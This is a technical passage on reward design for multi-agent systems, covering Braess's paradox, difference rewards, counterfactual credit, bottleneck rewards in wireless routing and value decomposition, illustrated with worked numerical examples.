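When a car joins a busy road from a ramp, it can delay many cars behind it, but its driver notices only their own delay. Such side effects cause trouble even if the designer has chosen the right score for the whole system. If each agent tries to improve only its own part of that score, the total can get worse, and sometimes every agent ends up worse off.

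### The delay a router adds for others

Many routing methods send each packet along the path with the lowest cost for that packet, where cost can stand for delay. These methods ignore how that choice can raise the cost of other packets. Wolpert and Tumer (2002) illustrate this with a small network in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*. Router X can send its packet through router A or router B, while router Y is sending a packet through B. The cost of each packet at B rises with the number of packets B handles, so if X chooses B, it raises the cost of Y's packet.

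Suppose a single packet costs 5 at A. At B, a single packet costs 2, but two packets cost 4 each. Y's packet is at B, so X's packet would cost 5 at A and 4 at B, and X chooses B. X's packet then costs 1 less than it would at A, but Y's packet costs 4 instead of 2.

To minimise the total cost, X would have to compare the cost of 5 at A with all the cost its packet adds at B. Two packets at B cost 8 in total and one costs 2, so X's packet adds 6, and A is the better choice. Sending smaller packets does not solve the problem. A packet a hundredth of the size does less harm to others, but its own cost shrinks too, so the harm is just as large relative to that cost.

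### Braess's paradox

Because of these side effects, adding a link to a network can make it worse. This is *Braess's paradox*, named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who described it in 1968. In Wolpert and Tumer's road example, two routes connect start and finish. The upper route begins with a road that costs each traveller 10x, where x is the number of travellers on it, and ends with a road that costs 50 + x. The lower route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order.

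Six travellers split evenly, three on each route, and each has a delay of 30 + 53 = 83. Then a new link with a delay of 10 + x opens from the middle of the upper route to the middle of the lower one. It creates a middle path that uses both 10x roads and avoids both 50 + x roads.

The first traveller to move from the upper route to the middle path reduces their total for the trip from 83 to 30 + 11 + 40 = 81. The three travellers on the lower route now share their last road with a fourth, which adds 10 to each of their totals. One of them then moves to the middle path as well, which reduces that traveller's total from 93 to 92.

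| Travellers on upper, lower and middle paths | Cost per traveller on each path | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 0 | 83, 83, – | 498 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 82, 93, 81 | 524 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 92, 92, 92 | 552 |

In the last row, no traveller gains by changing paths alone. Anyone who left the middle path would raise their travel time from 92 to 93, and anyone who joined it would raise theirs to 103. All six therefore have a travel time of 92, which is 9 more than before the link opened.

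The link helps a single traveller, whose travel time would be 31 with it and 61 without it. At higher loads it does harm because it draws travellers onto the two roads where each extra user delays the others most.

### Factoredness and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer call the score of the whole system its *world utility* and the score that an agent tries to raise its *private utility*. In the road example, the world utility is the negative of the total cost, and each traveller's private utility is the negative of that traveller's own cost. The private utilities add up to the world utility, but the travellers still raised the total cost from 498 to 552. Individual rewards that add up to the world utility are therefore not enough to ensure that agents raise it.

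A system is *factored* if a change in one agent's behaviour raises that agent's private utility exactly when it raises the world utility. The road example is not factored, because the first traveller to take the new link saved 2 while the total rose by 26.

The simplest way to make a system factored is to give every agent the world utility as its reward, called a global reward. But then an agent may not be able to detect the effect of its own actions. Suppose the total also includes the roads of another city, where costs vary by 200 from day to day. A traveller who leaves the middle path in the last row of the table lowers the total by 28, which is easy to miss among the daily variation.

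*Learnability* measures how strongly a private utility depends on the agent's own actions compared with everyone else's. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes it as a signal-to-noise ratio. In general, rewards cannot be both factored and completely free of other agents' influence for every agent, but designers can look for a factored reward with much less noise than the world utility. Another approach, covered in a later section, is to mix local and shared rewards.

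### Deriving the difference reward

The *difference reward* is the system's score minus the score it would have had without one agent's action. If G is the score, a is the list of all agents' actions and a₋ᵢ is the same list without agent i's action, then

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ)

The second term does not depend on what agent i does. Any change in agent i's action therefore changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount, so the system is factored.

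The subtraction also removes noise, because the other city's costs appear in both terms and cancel. Wolpert and Tumer call their version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

In the road example, G is a cost, so the difference measures how much one traveller adds to the total. With two travellers on each path, the total is 552. Removing one traveller from the middle path would reduce it to 399, so that traveller adds 153. Removing one from an outer path instead would reduce it to 429, so that traveller adds 123. The table shows how these figures arise from the roads each traveller uses.

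| Path | Paid by the traveller | Added to others' costs | Added to total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 40 + 12 + 40 = 92 | 30 + 1 + 30 = 61 | 153 |
| Upper or lower | 40 + 52 = 92 | 30 + 1 = 31 | 123 |

Both travellers have a cost of 92, so neither has a reason to move based on its own cost. But the one on the middle path adds almost twice as much to other people's costs. If this traveller moves to an outer path, the amount it adds to the total cost falls from 153 to 125. The new figure is 125 rather than 123 because the outer path now has a third user. The total cost falls by the same 28, from 552 to 524, as the proof shows it must.

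With the difference reward, the second traveller on the middle path also gains by leaving, and the travellers return to the even split with a total of 498. A toll equal to the cost each traveller adds for others would have the same effect.

The difference rewards do not add up to the system's score. At the 2-2-2 split, the amounts that the six travellers each add to the total travel time sum to 798, while the actual total is 552. Travellers on a busy road delay one another, so the same congestion is counted against several of them. A designer should therefore give each agent its own difference reward and judge the system by G.

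### Choosing what to compare with

The proof holds for any fixed alternative to the agent's action, but the choice of alternative affects learnability. On the production line with capacities of 10, 4 and 8 items an hour, removing any stage stops all output. If G is throughput, each stage therefore has a difference reward of 4. When stage 2 speeds up to 5 items an hour, all three rewards rise to 5, so each stage is effectively receiving the global reward.

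The designer could instead compare each stage with the same stage at its usual speed. Stage 2 then earns 1 for speeding up, and stage 1 earns nothing whichever stage speeds up, so the rewards show directly that stage 2 is the bottleneck.

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) notes that choosing a good default action can be hard. An alternative, the *aristocrat utility*, compares the result of the agent's action with the average result of all its possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each one.

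Neither choice helps when agents must change together, as on the line where two stages tie for the bottleneck. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes D++, a method for such cases that adds imagined copies of an agent and measures how the team's score would change.

The difference reward also can't correct a wrong system score. Suppose G is the group reward on the bracket line, and the preparing agent's actions are compared with pausing when the rack is full. The agent then gets a difference reward of 4 points an hour for making brackets that the line throws away.

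### The routing experiments

Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on four simulated networks of 5 to 18 routers, called Bootes, Hex, Butterfly and Ray, each with and without extra links. Traffic entered in waves, and the cost of passing through a router depended on its average load over a recent period. The results are averages over 20 runs.

The baseline was an idealised shortest-path algorithm. Each router had data on the recent loads of all routers, treated them as constant, and chose the path with the lowest cost for its own packets. Real routers work with older and less complete information, so the comparison favoured the baseline in this respect.

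In the learned version, each router had a separate agent for every destination. For each option, the agent looked up the past situation most similar to the one that option would create. It then chose the option whose match had the best recorded reward. That reward was based on the total cost of all traffic minus what the cost would have been without any traffic to the agent's destination.

The table gives average costs per packet for some of the cases. Loads are the amounts of traffic entering at each source.

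| Network and loads | Baseline, without extra links | Baseline, with extra links | Learned, without extra links | Learned, with extra links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootes, 1 and 1 | 6.35 | 8.35 | 6.35 | 5.93 |
| Hex, 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| Hex, 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| Hex, 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |
| Butterfly, 2, 2 and 2 | 123.3 | 133.3 | 124.0 | 122.5 |
| Ray, 4 and 4 | 165.4 | 197.7 | 166.0 | 165.6 |
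| Ray, 6 and 6 | 186.7 | 205.1 | 187.4 | 191.6 |

Hex is the road example with the same cost formulas. At a load of 3, the baseline's cost of 73 is exactly the cost per packet when all packets take the new middle path. The learned version sent less traffic over the link and lowered the cost. At a load of 4, the link raised the learned version's cost by about 2% and the baseline's by 21%.

Wolpert and Tumer report that the routing cost per packet is up to 32% higher under the baseline than under the learned version, but the first row of their results shows a 41% gap (8.35 against 5.93). In their simulations, all packets arrive before the next wave starts, so both methods deliver the same number. The difference is in the routing cost per packet, as on a road with fixed inflow, although Wolpert and Tumer describe the paradox as a loss of throughput.

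The learned version also relied on a second algorithm, which calculated the reward exactly from the loads of the whole network. A "steering" setting determined how often a router used this algorithm's choice, from 0 (the learner alone) to 1 (the exact algorithm alone). The results in the table use a setting of 0.5. Without steering, the learner only matched the baseline on Hex and did worse on Ray. It needed very little steering on Bootes and Butterfly.

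The experiments are better evidence for a factored reward than for the subtraction. Hex has only one destination, so removing all traffic to it leaves no cost to subtract, and every agent receives the total cost. Wolpert and Tumer did not compare their reward with a global reward on the other networks. The gains over the baseline could therefore come from counting the cost to others, whether or not the subtraction made learning easier.

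### Side effects over time

An agent's action can also harm agents that act later. *Load balancing* chooses routes that minimise the total cost of the traffic currently in the network, so it accounts for side effects on other current packets but not on future ones. Tumer and Wolpert (1999), in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, illustrate the problem with a router that sends one packet at a time over link A or link B, where each link's cost depends on how much the router has used it recently.

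In the numerical version of this example, the cost of link A is the square of its share of the last 1,000 packets, and the cost of link B is its share. Load balancing sends each packet over whichever link has the lower cost at that moment. It settles where the two costs are equal, with about 62% of packets on A and an average cost of about 0.382. The lowest possible average is about 0.369, with 55% of packets on A.

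At the load-balancing split, a packet's cost is 0.382 on either link. But a packet on A adds about 0.764 to the combined cost of the next 1,000 packets, while one on B adds 0.382. The same problem arose in the road example, where two paths had the same cost for the traveller but different effects on others.

In principle, the difference reward can include such delayed effects. Wolpert and Tumer define an agent's *effect set* as everything that its action influences, now or later. The second term of their formula sets all of this to zero, so the proof still holds. The designer therefore needs only a record of what happened and a formula for the score, and doesn't have to work out how the network would have developed without the action.

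This convenience makes the reward harder to learn from. The more a designer removes from the second term, the less noise cancels out, and removing everything leaves the global reward. The effect set is also hard to determine. Wolpert and Tumer used a rough estimate in their experiments and ignored the effect of current traffic on the cost of later waves. The exact algorithm behind the steering was therefore equivalent to load balancing and had the same weakness.

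### Estimating the missing outcome

Without a formula for the score, calculating the difference reward requires a *counterfactual*, the outcome of a situation that did not happen. A simulator can provide this outcome by rerunning the same moment without the agent's action. Moghaddasi cites a 2007 study of air traffic by Kagan Tumer and Adrian Agogino, who ran their simulator once more for each agent. Real networks and factories can't return to an earlier moment, so researchers have tried to learn the missing outcome from experience.

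The best-known method is COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. It trains a neural network, the critic, to predict the team's future reward for each action an agent could take. An agent's credit is the prediction for its chosen action minus the weighted average of the predictions for all its actions, as in the aristocrat utility.

Castellini and colleagues argue that predicting only the immediate reward is easier than training a critic, because the critic's target keeps changing as the agents learn. They compared the two approaches on a 10 × 10 grid, in one task where agents had to spread out over landmarks and another where agents had to keep a moving prey in sight. They also tested exact difference rewards, calculated from the true reward function.

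Agents with exact difference rewards learned good policies for every team size. Agents with a learned reward model did better than COMA in both tasks. They came close to the exact version in the prey task, but fell well short of it in the landmark task when there were more agents. The model's errors there grew for combinations of actions that the agents rarely tried, and calculating a counterfactual requires predicting rewards for those combinations.

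Castellini and colleagues also offer a proof that their subtraction leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. The proof works for a single step but has a gap over several steps, because the later situations used to calculate the subtracted term depend on the agent's earlier actions.

### Replaying a wildfire

Moghaddasi's experiments allow a closer check of learned credit. In his FLARE simulator, eight hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft fight a spreading fire on a 64 × 64 grid. The program can replay any moment with different actions and the same random events. For training, it replayed one step without an agent's firefighting and gave the agent credit for the burning the agent had prevented.

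Replays have to use the same random events because chance affects the fire far more than one agent does. In a separate test under earlier rules, using different random events made the variance of the credit 934 times larger, and almost half of the credits were negative, even though firefighting can never increase burning in the simulation.

Moghaddasi kept the learning algorithm the same and compared several rewards, with eight training runs for each. The burn score measures how long the cells of the map burned, so lower is better. It was 26.6% with a shared reward, 24.7% with a local reward for treating cells at or next to the fire, and 20.9% with the difference reward. The difference reward had a lower burn score in all eight paired comparisons with each of the other two. It still performed best when Moghaddasi changed the rules on water and firebreaks.

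Under one-step credit, a crew that holds back a fire for ten steps may still collect more credit than one that puts it out in the first step, which leaves it no fire to fight. The lower burn scores suggest that this was not a serious problem in FLARE, but it could matter in other systems.

Agents trained with credit from a COMA-style critic scored 27.0%, no better than with the shared reward. In half of these training runs, the policy got stuck and could no longer change. Removing the limit that caused this did not improve the score, so the stuck runs are probably not the main reason the critic failed to help.

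To find out what was wrong, Moghaddasi tested four of the critics against replays that ran to the end of the episode. Testing one agent at one moment took 320 replays, 16 for each of 20 possible actions. The critics predicted the team's total reward well, explaining 91–95% of its variation. But the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large, and 20 to 42 times too large in a more precise test at earlier moments. They also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft.

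In the road example, a model that predicts the total cost of 552 to within 5% can still assign credit poorly. Its error could be almost 28, which is as much as the total changes when a traveller leaves the middle path. Errors cancel if they are the same for both paths, but training on the total does not ensure this.

These results come from one simulator and one type of critic. Even the replays were too noisy to establish the correct order of an agent's actions, so they mainly show that the credit was too large. The results are still a good reason to test credit directly where replay is possible, instead of relying on how well a critic predicts the total.

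### Newer ways to obtain the counterfactual

In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train a model that takes the observed outcome and predicts how it would have differed under another action, with the same chance events. In a packet network, such a model could take the day's background traffic from the record and predict only the effect of a different route.

Kim and colleagues prove that this model is easier to learn than an ordinary predictive model when the surroundings are much harder to predict than the effect of an action. They report better policies in such settings. The most direct way to train the model uses pairs of outcomes with the same random events, which usually requires a simulator. They also propose a method that doesn't need such pairs and instead uses an ordinary model to infer the randomness behind an observed outcome.

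Teams of language models are easier to replay, because their shared text can record everything the agents have used. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) restarts a team from a recorded point and tries a different message. Both runs then start from exactly the same state, unless some component has memory that the text does not record. Replaying still takes considerable computation. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the amount grows with the length of the record and the number of messages.

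*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses a comparison that needs less computation for pairs in which one model proposes the reasoning and the other writes the final answer. In some pairs, the second model solved mathematics problems better alone than with its partner. The first model's average difference reward would then be negative, while a shared reward would still give it credit for every correct answer.

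## Rewarding final output or the slowest link directly

How well a difference reward works depends on the system score used to compute it, which the designer still has to choose. The direct choice is to reward every agent for items that leave the system or, on a network route, for the data rate of the slowest link. Discarded brackets, repeated passes and dropped packets then add nothing to the reward. This corrects the objective, but the agents often can't tell from the reward which of their actions helped.

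### A late and shared signal

A reward for final output comes late and depends on many other agents, as in the Bay Bridge and Interstate 696 simulations. If an item takes 30 minutes to pass through a production line and one item leaves every minute, better work at the first stage affects the reward only after 30 other items have left.

A useful action may not change the reward, as on the line where two stages tied for the bottleneck. If the three links of a route can carry 2, 3 and 9 Mb/s and the agent at the 3 Mb/s link finds a setting that raises it to 8, the route still carries 2 Mb/s. With no change in reward, the agent may drop the setting before the slowest link improves. A reward for the sum of the link rates would rise immediately from 14 to 19, but it would also rise if only the fastest link improved.

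### Why adding rewards does not fit a minimum

Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, estimates the value of each action in each situation as the immediate reward plus the best value available in the next situation, usually discounted. These values are therefore totals that build up step by step, whereas a route's throughput is limited by its slowest link. A route with link rates of 9, 2 and 9 Mb/s has a total of 20 and one with three links of 5 Mb/s has a total of 15, but the second route carries more than twice as much data.

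*Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Routing and Spectrum Access in Physical Layer* (Cui and Yu, 2021) adapted Q-learning to this problem. In the paper's simulated wireless networks, an agent builds a route hop by hop, choosing the next relay and a frequency band each time. The rate of a hop depends on the ratio of its signal strength to interference and noise (SINR).

The obvious reward is zero for every hop except the last, which earns the lowest rate on the route. But if an early hop is slow, it determines this reward whatever the agent does afterwards. Cui and Yu instead wait until the route is complete and score each choice by the lowest SINR from that node onward:

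Q̃ₜ = min(SINRₜ, SINRₜ₊₁, …, SINRₕ)

Here t is the current hop and h is the last one. The table applies the rule to a four-hop route. It uses rates instead of SINR because a higher SINR always means a higher rate in bands of equal width.

| Hop | Rate (Mb/s) | Sum from this hop onward | Minimum of the whole route | Minimum from this hop onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 21 | 2 | 5 |
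| 3 | 5 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 9 |

If the agent chose a 3 Mb/s link for the second hop, the minimum of the whole route would still be 2 Mb/s, but the onward minimum at that hop would fall from 5 to 3 Mb/s. The agent therefore gets useful feedback on the second hop even though the first was slow. Ignoring earlier hops is safe when the agent can predict the results of its choices, because a higher onward minimum can never lower the minimum of the whole route.

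Using completed routes also avoids a problem with ordinary Q-learning, which updates each estimate from the estimate for the next situation and so can spread errors. When Cui and Yu tried Q-learning with a redefined reward, the agent overestimated values in all situations, even with a standard correction.

### Results in wireless routing

Cui and Yu tested the trained agent on 500 random layouts, each with 65 relays, three data flows and eight frequency bands in a square kilometre. They compared it with simple rules for choosing the next relay.

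| Method | Total rate of the three flows (Mb/s) | Rate of the slowest flow (Mb/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 4.90 | 0.619 |
| Closest to destination, among 4 strongest neighbours | 4.56 | 0.517 |
| Best direction, among 10 strongest neighbours | 2.92 | 0.352 |
| Closest to destination, among 10 strongest neighbours | 1.76 | 0.238 |

The agent's lead in total rate shrinks to 7% against the best-tuned simple rule, though a designer would not know in advance that four neighbours work best. None of the comparisons uses an agent trained on summed rates, so the results show that the bottleneck reward works but not how much it adds over a summed-rate reward.

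A reward for the slowest link does not penalize extra hops, and the agent's routes averaged 13.2 hops. When Cui and Yu multiplied the reward by 0.8 for each remaining hop, routes shortened to 5.3 hops, but the total rate fell by 58% to 2.07 Mb/s. A designer who cares about delay as well as throughput has to compromise between these results.

The researchers also lowered the transmission power of every link that was faster than its route's bottleneck, until its rate roughly matched the bottleneck's. This reduced interference and raised the total rate by 8% and the slowest flow's rate by 14%. Goldratt's advice to make other stages follow the bottleneck's pace works here for a similar reason, since excess speed at one link harms others. A reward for the sum of link rates would have penalized the power cuts.

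Each agent maximises the rate of its own flow, so the bottleneck reward does not make the flows cooperate. Cui and Yu let the flows choose their routes again in a second round, with the slowest flows choosing last so that they could avoid the others' interference. The agent's lead over the best-direction rule fell from 104% with two flows to 10% with six. Cui and Yu attribute the drop to interference patterns that differed from those in training, which had three flows.

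*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Routing for Heterogeneous Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*, a 2025 paper from the US Army Research Laboratory, extended the approach to nodes with several kinds of radio. With 15 subbands per radio, the trained agent's routes averaged 9.01 Mb/s, compared with 10 Mb/s for a centralised algorithm that searches for the route whose slowest link is fastest. With that many subbands, routes can avoid interfering with themselves, so the centralised result is close to the best possible. With only five subbands per radio, the trained agent did better than the centralised algorithm, which ignores interference from hops it has not yet added.

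*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-flow Routing in Heterogeneous Wireless Networks* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) added further flows. The goal is to maximize the sum of the flows' rates, with each flow's rate set by its slowest link. This combination is right for such a network because the links of a route work in series and the flows run in parallel. Two flows carried a total of 18.2 Mb/s with five subbands per radio, compared with 16.2 Mb/s with two subbands. Using more than five lowered the total because each subband became narrower.

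Both 2025 studies cite Cui and Yu's method and explain that a slow early hop can hide the effect of later choices. But their printed formula assigns every hop the minimum over the whole route rather than from that hop onward. This may only be loose notation. If the researchers trained on the whole-route minimum, their results suggest it is usable despite the weaker signal. Over many routes with different early hops, a better later choice still receives a higher reward on average.

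### Adding a memory of past rewards

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, turn a minimum into a sum that ordinary algorithms can maximise. The agent's description of its situation includes one extra number, the lowest reward so far. The first step earns its original reward. After that, a step earns zero unless it sets a new low, in which case it earns the (negative) change in the minimum:

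new reward = min(0, original reward − lowest reward so far)

If the original rewards are 7, 5, 9 and 2, the new ones are 7, −2, 0 and −3, which add up to 2, the minimum of the original rewards. Nägele and colleagues prove that the sum of the new rewards and the minimum of the original ones have the same expected value under any policy, so an unmodified standard algorithm can work on the new rewards. This equality holds only without discounting. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the four new rewards would add up to about 3.01 instead of 2.

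The memory matters when outcomes are uncertain. In an example from the paper, the first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe reward of 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with 90% probability and −2 with 10%. The agent tries to maximize the expected minimum of the two rewards. If the first reward was 1, the gamble is better, with an expected minimum of 0.7 instead of 0. If it was −1, the safe reward is better, because the gamble can't raise the minimum but could lower it to −2.

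| Choice in the second step | Expected minimum |
|---|---|
| Gamble only if the first reward was 1 | −0.15 |
| Always gamble | −0.20 |
| Always play safe | −0.50 |

An agent without the memory can't follow the best rule. According to Nägele and colleagues, an update rule that Wei Cui and Wei Yu published in 2023 always chooses the safe option here, because its guarantees cover only predictable environments. The onward minimum from Cui and Yu's 2021 paper would always gamble, since the gamble's reward averages 0.7. Always gambling is the better fixed choice in this example, but if the first reward were always −1, gambling would give −1.1 instead of the safe option's −1. The whole-route minimum would choose correctly in that case, because it includes the earlier reward.

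On small grids with predictable rewards, the memory method did slightly better on average than the 2023 rule and trained equally fast. Unlike the routing studies, Nägele and colleagues also compared a non-cumulative objective with a summed substitute. They trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while limiting its top speed. Agents penalised for the highest speed balanced speed and the other landing goals better than agents penalised for the sum of squared speeds.

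Like exit rewards, this method can leave agents without any reward for long stretches. In search problems with many hundreds of steps, agents that earned a reward only for improving on their best result so far learned slowly at first. The researchers suspect that these agents received zero reward for almost the entire run.

In wireless routing, later hops can interfere with earlier ones, so the lowest rate recorded halfway along a route may no longer be correct once the route is complete. Cui and Yu's method avoids this by calculating all rates at the end.

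### Dividing a team's value between agents

The memory handles a minimum over successive steps, whereas on a production line the minimum is over stages that work at the same time. The designer can measure that minimum and give it to every agent as a reward, but each agent must still learn how its own action affects the minimum.

Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method that Sunehag and colleagues introduced to prevent lazy agents, learn a separate value for each agent from the shared reward alone. The method assumes that the team's value is approximately a sum:

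Q(all observations, all actions) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Q_d(h_d, a_d)

Here hᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far, and aᵢ is its next action. During training, the algorithm compares the sum with the team's results and adjusts all the individual values together. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest individual value. Because the values are added, these separate choices also maximise the sum, so the agents need no central controller.

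VDN does not change the team's shared reward, which can be finished output. It approximates how the agents' actions combine by summing per-agent values, and a poor approximation can lead to poor actions.

QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the sum with a mixer, a more flexible neural network that can depend on the state of the whole system. The mixer must be *monotone*, meaning that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value. This lets each agent still choose its own best action separately.

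### Three agents and one minimum

Suppose three agents each choose an effort of 0 or 1. The team's output is the smallest of the three efforts, so it produces 1 unit only if everyone works. Each working agent costs 0.3. The team's score is output minus cost:

| Agents working | Output | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

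The best choice is for all three to work. Suppose the training data contain all eight combinations of efforts equally often, and the algorithm fits a sum of individual values to the team's scores. One agent's effort produces output only when the other two also work, which happens in a quarter of the data. Its average effect on the score is therefore 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05. Each agent then maximizes its fitted value by idling, and the team scores 0 instead of 0.1.

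Without the cost, working would raise the score by 0.25 on average, and the additive fit would choose correctly. It would still predict a score of 0.5 instead of 1 when everyone works, but the agents only need the right ranking of their actions. The problem gets worse in larger teams. With ten agents and a cost of 0.09 each, the score when everyone works is again 0.1, but one agent's effort completes the output in only 1 of the 512 combinations of the others' efforts.

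A monotone mixer can represent the plain minimum, since more effort never lowers it, but it can't exactly represent the version with costs. If the other two agents idle, an agent that works lowers the score from 0 to −0.3. If they both work, it raises the score from −0.6 to 0.1 by working too. No fixed ranking of "work" and "idle" for that agent fits both cases.

However, the mixer may still lead to the right decision. On the uniform data, the monotone function with the smallest squared error gives 0.1 when all three work and about −0.39 otherwise, so the agents would choose to work. If each agent worked in only 30% of the data, the closest monotone function would lead them to idle. The mixer's advantage over a sum therefore depends on how often the agents work together during training.

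### Getting stuck under the right objective

The same difficulty arises without approximating the team's value. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* that agents can settle on a poor joint policy even when they follow the exact gradient of the correct objective. That objective is the team's long-run average reward per time step, so discounting does not cause the problem.

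In their example, two agents each choose action a or b. The team earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the agents choose a. The average reward is then

J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Raising p increases J only if q is above 1/3, and raising q increases J only if p is above 1/3. If both probabilities start below 1/3, each agent therefore learns to choose b, and the team earns 1 instead of 2. Neither agent can then gain by switching alone. A central controller that chose pairs of actions would avoid this outcome, because it could move directly from both agents choosing b to both choosing a.

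The three-agent example has the same trap. If the agents work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, raising p₁ changes the expected score at a rate of p₂p₃ − 0.3. When each probability is 50%, this rate is −0.05, the same value as in the additive fit, so agents that learn independently will gradually stop working. If each started above about 55%, they would all learn to work.

Zhang and colleagues give another example, in which an agent must choose left or right without seeing the state of the system. Choosing each direction half the time earns 2/3 on average, and the slope of the objective there is zero. Choosing left a quarter of the time would earn about 0.77. This proves that a zero slope does not guarantee a good policy, but it is weaker evidence that agents would get stuck in practice, because an even split is the worst policy here and a small random change during training would move the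 agent away from it.

Zhang and colleagues address this by adding a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random each agent's choices are. With a large enough bonus, the objective has a single peak, and they prove that their algorithm approaches it, up to errors from limited data and information. But the policy at that peak may differ from the best policy without the bonus.

In the example with actions a and b, a bonus weight just above 0.75 leaves a single peak, where each agent chooses a about 91% of the time and the team receives a reward of about 1.66. Removing the bonus gradually would then let the agents reach 2. The same approach fails in the three-agent example. At a weight of 0.3, if all three agents work equally often, the single peak has each working about 36% of the time. Removing the bonus gradually then leads them to idle, because 36% is below the 55% above which working brings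 more reward than idling.

### Average, minimum and fair rewards in Wi-Fi

The choice of shared reward affects this kind of trap in neighbouring Wi-Fi networks. *Coordinated Multi-Armed Bandits for Improved Spatial Reuse in Wi-Fi* (Wilhelmi, Bellalta and colleagues, 2024) simulates networks that each adjust their transmission power and the signal strength above which they wait for a neighbour to finish transmitting. The agents are *bandits*, simple learners that repeatedly pick one of a few settings and come to favour those with the highest rewards.

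Each network's own reward is its throughput divided by the most it could achieve without neighbours. The researchers compared this selfish reward with three shared ones:

- The *average* reward is the mean of the networks' own rewards.
- The *max-min* reward is the lowest of them.
- The *proportional-fair* reward is the sum of their logarithms, so doubling a slow network's throughput counts as much as doubling a fast one's.

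These networks run in parallel, each delivering its own traffic, so the minimum measures how well the worst-off network does. If they were links in series, the minimum would measure the throughput of the whole system. Here the average is closer to total output, and is proportional to it when all networks have the same maximum rate.

In a test with two symmetrically placed networks, both did best with low power and a high tolerance for the other's signal. The table shows how often the agents chose this setting under two learning methods. *Epsilon-greedy* mostly repeats the best setting found so far and occasionally tries a random one. *Thompson sampling* draws a reward for each setting from an estimated range, which made it explore much more at the start.

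| Reward | Best setting chosen, epsilon-greedy | Best setting chosen, Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Own throughput | 5% | – |
| Average | 92% | 60% |
| Proportional-fair | 92% | 58% |
| Max-min | 2% | 58% |

Under the max-min reward, epsilon-greedy agents spent 90% of the time on a setting with high power and low tolerance, almost the same result as with selfish rewards. All three shared rewards have the same best joint setting here, so a difference in what they favor can't explain the result. Wilhelmi and colleagues explain that the max-min reward penalizes unequal results too heavily, even when one network has already found the best setting.

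Suppose, for example, that each network reaches 50% of its maximum when both use the cautious setting and 90% when both switch. If only one switches, it falls to 30% and its neighbour rises to 100%.

| Networks that have switched | Average | Minimum | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.39 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.21 |

The average and the sum of logarithms rise with each switch, so the agents can reach the best setting by switching one at a time. The minimum falls after the first switch and recovers only after the second. If switching left the first network with less than 25% of its maximum, the sum of logarithms would also fall after the first switch. The average could not fall in this example, because the neighbour gains 50 percentage points and the first network can lose at most 50.

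More exploration can also help agents escape the trap. With Thompson sampling, the max-min agents chose the best setting more often than any other, because they tried enough combinations to see both networks switch. However, throughput was lower during the first 100 of the 300 simulated seconds, when the agents still often used the cautious setting. Epsilon-greedy therefore achieved higher mean throughput under the average and proportional-fair rewards, which had no such trap.

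Wilhelmi and colleagues also simulated nine networks on a grid. They report that coordinated bandits can raise mean throughput by 15% over current Wi-Fi operation and the lowest network's throughput by 210%. The simulations assume that agents share their rewards instantly and without errors, so real gains could be smaller.

The designer can't avoid the minimum as easily on a relay chain or production line, where the slowest stage sets the throughput. One option is to train the agents on a reward that responds to more of their actions and evaluate the result by finished output. A later section covers a packet-routing reward of this kind, which combines local signals with the load on the busiest link.

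## Local rewards that preserve throughput

Agents usually learn more easily when an action earns a reward soon afterwards. A point for every processed item provides such a reward, but it can favour a joint policy that finishes fewer items. A designer can take back the points for items that never leave the system, so that only finished output is rewarded in the end. In a network, agents can instead follow a rule that compares nearby queues and works for any load the network can carry.

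### Charging for lost and unfinished items

On a line that pays one point per item at each stage, suppose the designer charges j points for every item lost or left waiting after stage j, which is what the group has earned from it. By the accounting identity for a line of n stages, the summed reward then equals n times the finished output:

(N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ) − Σ j(Bⱼ + Lⱼ) = n × Nₙ

An item that fails final inspection incurs a penalty of n points. If the stages earn different amounts, the penalty is the total points earned on that item so far. When a stage uses up stock from an earlier period, the penalty becomes a credit.

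In the labour example, charging 1 point per unfinished item cuts the reward for starting 12 items and finishing none from 12 points to 0, while finishing 3 still earns 6. On the three-stage line, the charges reduce plan A's reward from 240 to 180 and plan B's from 225 to 216, so plan B, which finishes more items, now has the higher reward.

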